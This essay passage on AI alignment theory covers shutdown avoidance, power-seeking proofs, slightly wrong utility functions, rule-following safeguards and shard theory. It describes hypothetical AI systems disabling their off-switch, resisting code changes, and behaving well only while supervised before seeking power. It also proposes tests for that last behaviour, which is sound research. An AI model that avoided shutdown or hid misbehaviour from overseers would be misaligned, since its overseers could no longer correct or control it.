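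Context-dependent values can change how often an agent avoids shutdown. Suppose a robot can shut down at work and, if it is still on, can shut down at home. With one fixed, randomly drawn utility function over the four end states, it chooses the same way in both places, so it ends the day still on 3 times in 4. If each place activates a separate value with its own random preferences, the robot must prefer staying on in both places, which happens 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the time, or about 56%.

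But this assumes that the robot considers only the choice in front of it. If the value active at work favours staying on, the robot might foresee what will happen at home and disable the switch before leaving. That would bring the figure back to 3 in 4. The extra safety came from the robot's lack of foresight, so it could disappear as the robot became more capable.

### Goals that fit the training

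Training narrows the range of goals an agent might learn, but it may still leave many possible. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received, and that every such goal is equally likely. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

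Suppose the agent enters a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or stay on and go to any of *n* states that it could visit repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown best, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of them gives a new goal that makes staying on better. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent met neither shutdown nor that state in training. There are *n* possible swaps, and each gives a different goal, so at least *n* goals in every *n* + 1 favour staying on, which is 3 in 4 when *n* is 3.

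The true share can be much higher, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose all four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each further visit to a state counts half as much as the one before. Staying in one state forever then earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times its reward. Shutdown is best only if its reward is more than twice each of the others, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Turner and colleagues instead treat shutdown as a state in which the agent keeps collecting reward, which makes the chance 1 in 4 again.

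Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If every state, including shutdown, had a reward of −1, the agent would do best to shut down right away and receive the −1 only once.

Krakovna and Kramar's most important assumption for the dispute about shards is that a goal consists of outcomes the agent favours or disfavours. Their proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned to stop when told, as a rule about its own conduct. They also assume that we can't predict from what the agent learned in training which of the new states it will prefer. A shard theorist might expect the agent's values to be weak in such an unfamiliar situation, leaving it with little preference either way. Krakovna and Kramar list their main assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

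Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that the idea will predict much. We can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a million dollars may be more useful than a seat in parliament to someone who wants a yacht, but less useful to someone who wants to change the law. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

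### Small mistakes in a utility function

Another argument is that a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if its utility function were even slightly wrong. Shah replied that this depends on the mistake. Suppose a function should give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but it also gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, and the worst result is a stubbed toe. Getting a broad concept wrong would be much more serious. For instance, if the function left out that people want their experiences to reflect reality, an agent that maximised it might put everyone in a pleasant simulation.

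The toe mistake is harmless partly because no history scores above 1. If the history with the stubbed toe scored 2, the agent would aim for it every time. Another reason is that a stubbed toe isn't very bad. If the function gave 1 to a history in which everyone died, the agent would have no reason to avoid that history, although it might be unlikely to pick it from a million others with the same score.

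But nobody could score histories one at a time, because a hundred events that may or may not happen make more than 10³⁰ possible histories. A designer would need a general concept of an acceptable history, and a mistake in that concept would change the scores of a vast number of histories. So Shah hasn't given a recipe for safe AI. His argument shows that "a slightly wrong utility function" covers harmless mistakes as well as terrible ones, and he recommends stating the warning in terms of slightly wrong goals instead.

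### Preferences about actions as a safeguard

Designers could also control how an AI behaves with a utility function that assigns only 0 or 1. A writer on LessWrong recently proposed this in reply to the claim that any AI coherent enough to avoid exploitation will ignore rules and seek unlimited resources. The writer's counterexample uses two trading programs, the first of which maximizes only profit. The second scores 1 for copying the first when the first would act legally, 1 for making no trades when the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise.

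Suppose the profit-seeking program makes $10, $12 and $8 on three days of legal trading and $40 on a fourth day by fraud. It finishes with $70, compared with $30 for the law-abiding program, which has lost nothing by its own standards. Both programs maximise a utility function, so we can't use that fact to predict which of them will commit fraud. Total profit, unlike U(h, a), is a function that a program could fail to maximise.

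The safeguard covers only what the rule forbids. If the profit-seeking program would legally buy up its rivals or copy itself onto more computers, the law-abiding one would do the same. The exact preference matters too. A program that wants as little fraud as possible over its lifetime, unlike one that simply won't commit fraud, might resist any change to its code that could make it less honest. Shah similarly accepted that a superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, unlike his twitching robot, because it might gather resources to do so.

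Developers could build the law-abiding program by first training the profit-seeking one, then training another to imitate it within the rules. Two training runs might roughly double the cost. Another method, called MONA, rewards each step based on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of it. This gives the system no reason to start a plan that would tamper with its reward several steps later.

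The writer concedes that all this gets harder with stronger systems. Developers can measure profit the same day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A very advanced AI might deceive its overseers, or the original profit-seeking system might do serious harm before anyone could train its replacement. People may also want AI to act more freely as they give it more authority. If AI becomes far more capable than people and oversight is weak, systems with goals about the state of the whole world will probably win. The writer therefore hopes to make AI trustworthy at about human level, pause there, and use its help to decide what to do next.

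Context-dependent values may make this safeguard less reliable. If a program's refusal to commit fraud is active only in situations like those in training, an unfamiliar kind of fraud may not trigger it. A utility function that scored every illegal trade 0 would not have this gap. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name, which suggests that this is a practical concern. So if shard theory is right, an AI may be less likely to pursue one goal in every situation, but also less likely to follow a rule consistently.

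### The same danger in the language of shards

Soares's criticism of shard theory shows that an argument for danger doesn't have to begin with a single utility function. He was replying to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in which Turner imagines training an AI to value diamonds. The AI does increasingly hard tasks, such as solving mazes and winning simulated chess games, and at the end of each it finds a diamond and receives a reward.

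Soares doubts that training focused on diamonds would teach an AI to think. He expects that tasks hard enough to teach thinking would also strengthen unrelated goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also come to value things that accompany diamonds, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Once it could reflect on these values and act on a large scale, its best plan would probably fill the universe with something other than diamonds.

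Turner replied that the AI could value diamonds as well as the things that accompany them, and that if it valued diamonds strongly, it would then act to protect that value. He agreed that the diamond value might fail to form properly, and said this was a main way he expected the story to go wrong. He also wasn't trying to create a diamond maximiser, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

Even if the right value survives, its influence depends on how the AI trades it off against its other values. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources and cares about human welfare and staples, with staples counting twice as much. If the benefit of each is proportional to the resources spent on it, the AI spends everything on staples. If the benefit grows with the square root of the resources, it spends 20 units on people and 80 on staples. An AI that cares about people could therefore leave them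 with nothing, and we can't rule this out just by saying that it has many values.

Commenters disagreed about what human evolution suggests. One argued that people have separate desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety, instead of one desire to spread their genes, and that they have kept having children as they grew smarter and more powerful. Another replied that people tend to have fewer children as education and income rise, and that contraception lets them have sex without reproducing. If birth rates stay below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, almost no descendants will eventually be left. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the last, and the tenth is about 3% of the original size. That decline fits Soares's prediction, but it is weak evidence that nothing of the intended value would remain, since many people still want children.

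*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also makes a case for AI risk that doesn't rely on utility functions. It argues that many broad, misaligned goals would give an AI system reason to seek power. During training, the system would behave well because it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the rewards it earned would reinforce its goals. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

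Such a system would appear to have good values in one context and bad values in another, although its goal was the same and only its expectation of being penalised had changed. If its good values were inactive in unfamiliar settings, training it in more settings should help. But if it was acting on beliefs about supervision, the same training might only make it better at judging when it could get away with misbehaving. Developers could test this by changing what the system believes about supervision while keeping the task the same. They could also give it unfamiliar tasks while it believes it is being supervised. If it behaves well on those but badly on familiar tasks when it expects no penalty, its beliefs about supervision explain its behaviour better than values that switch on and off with the setting.
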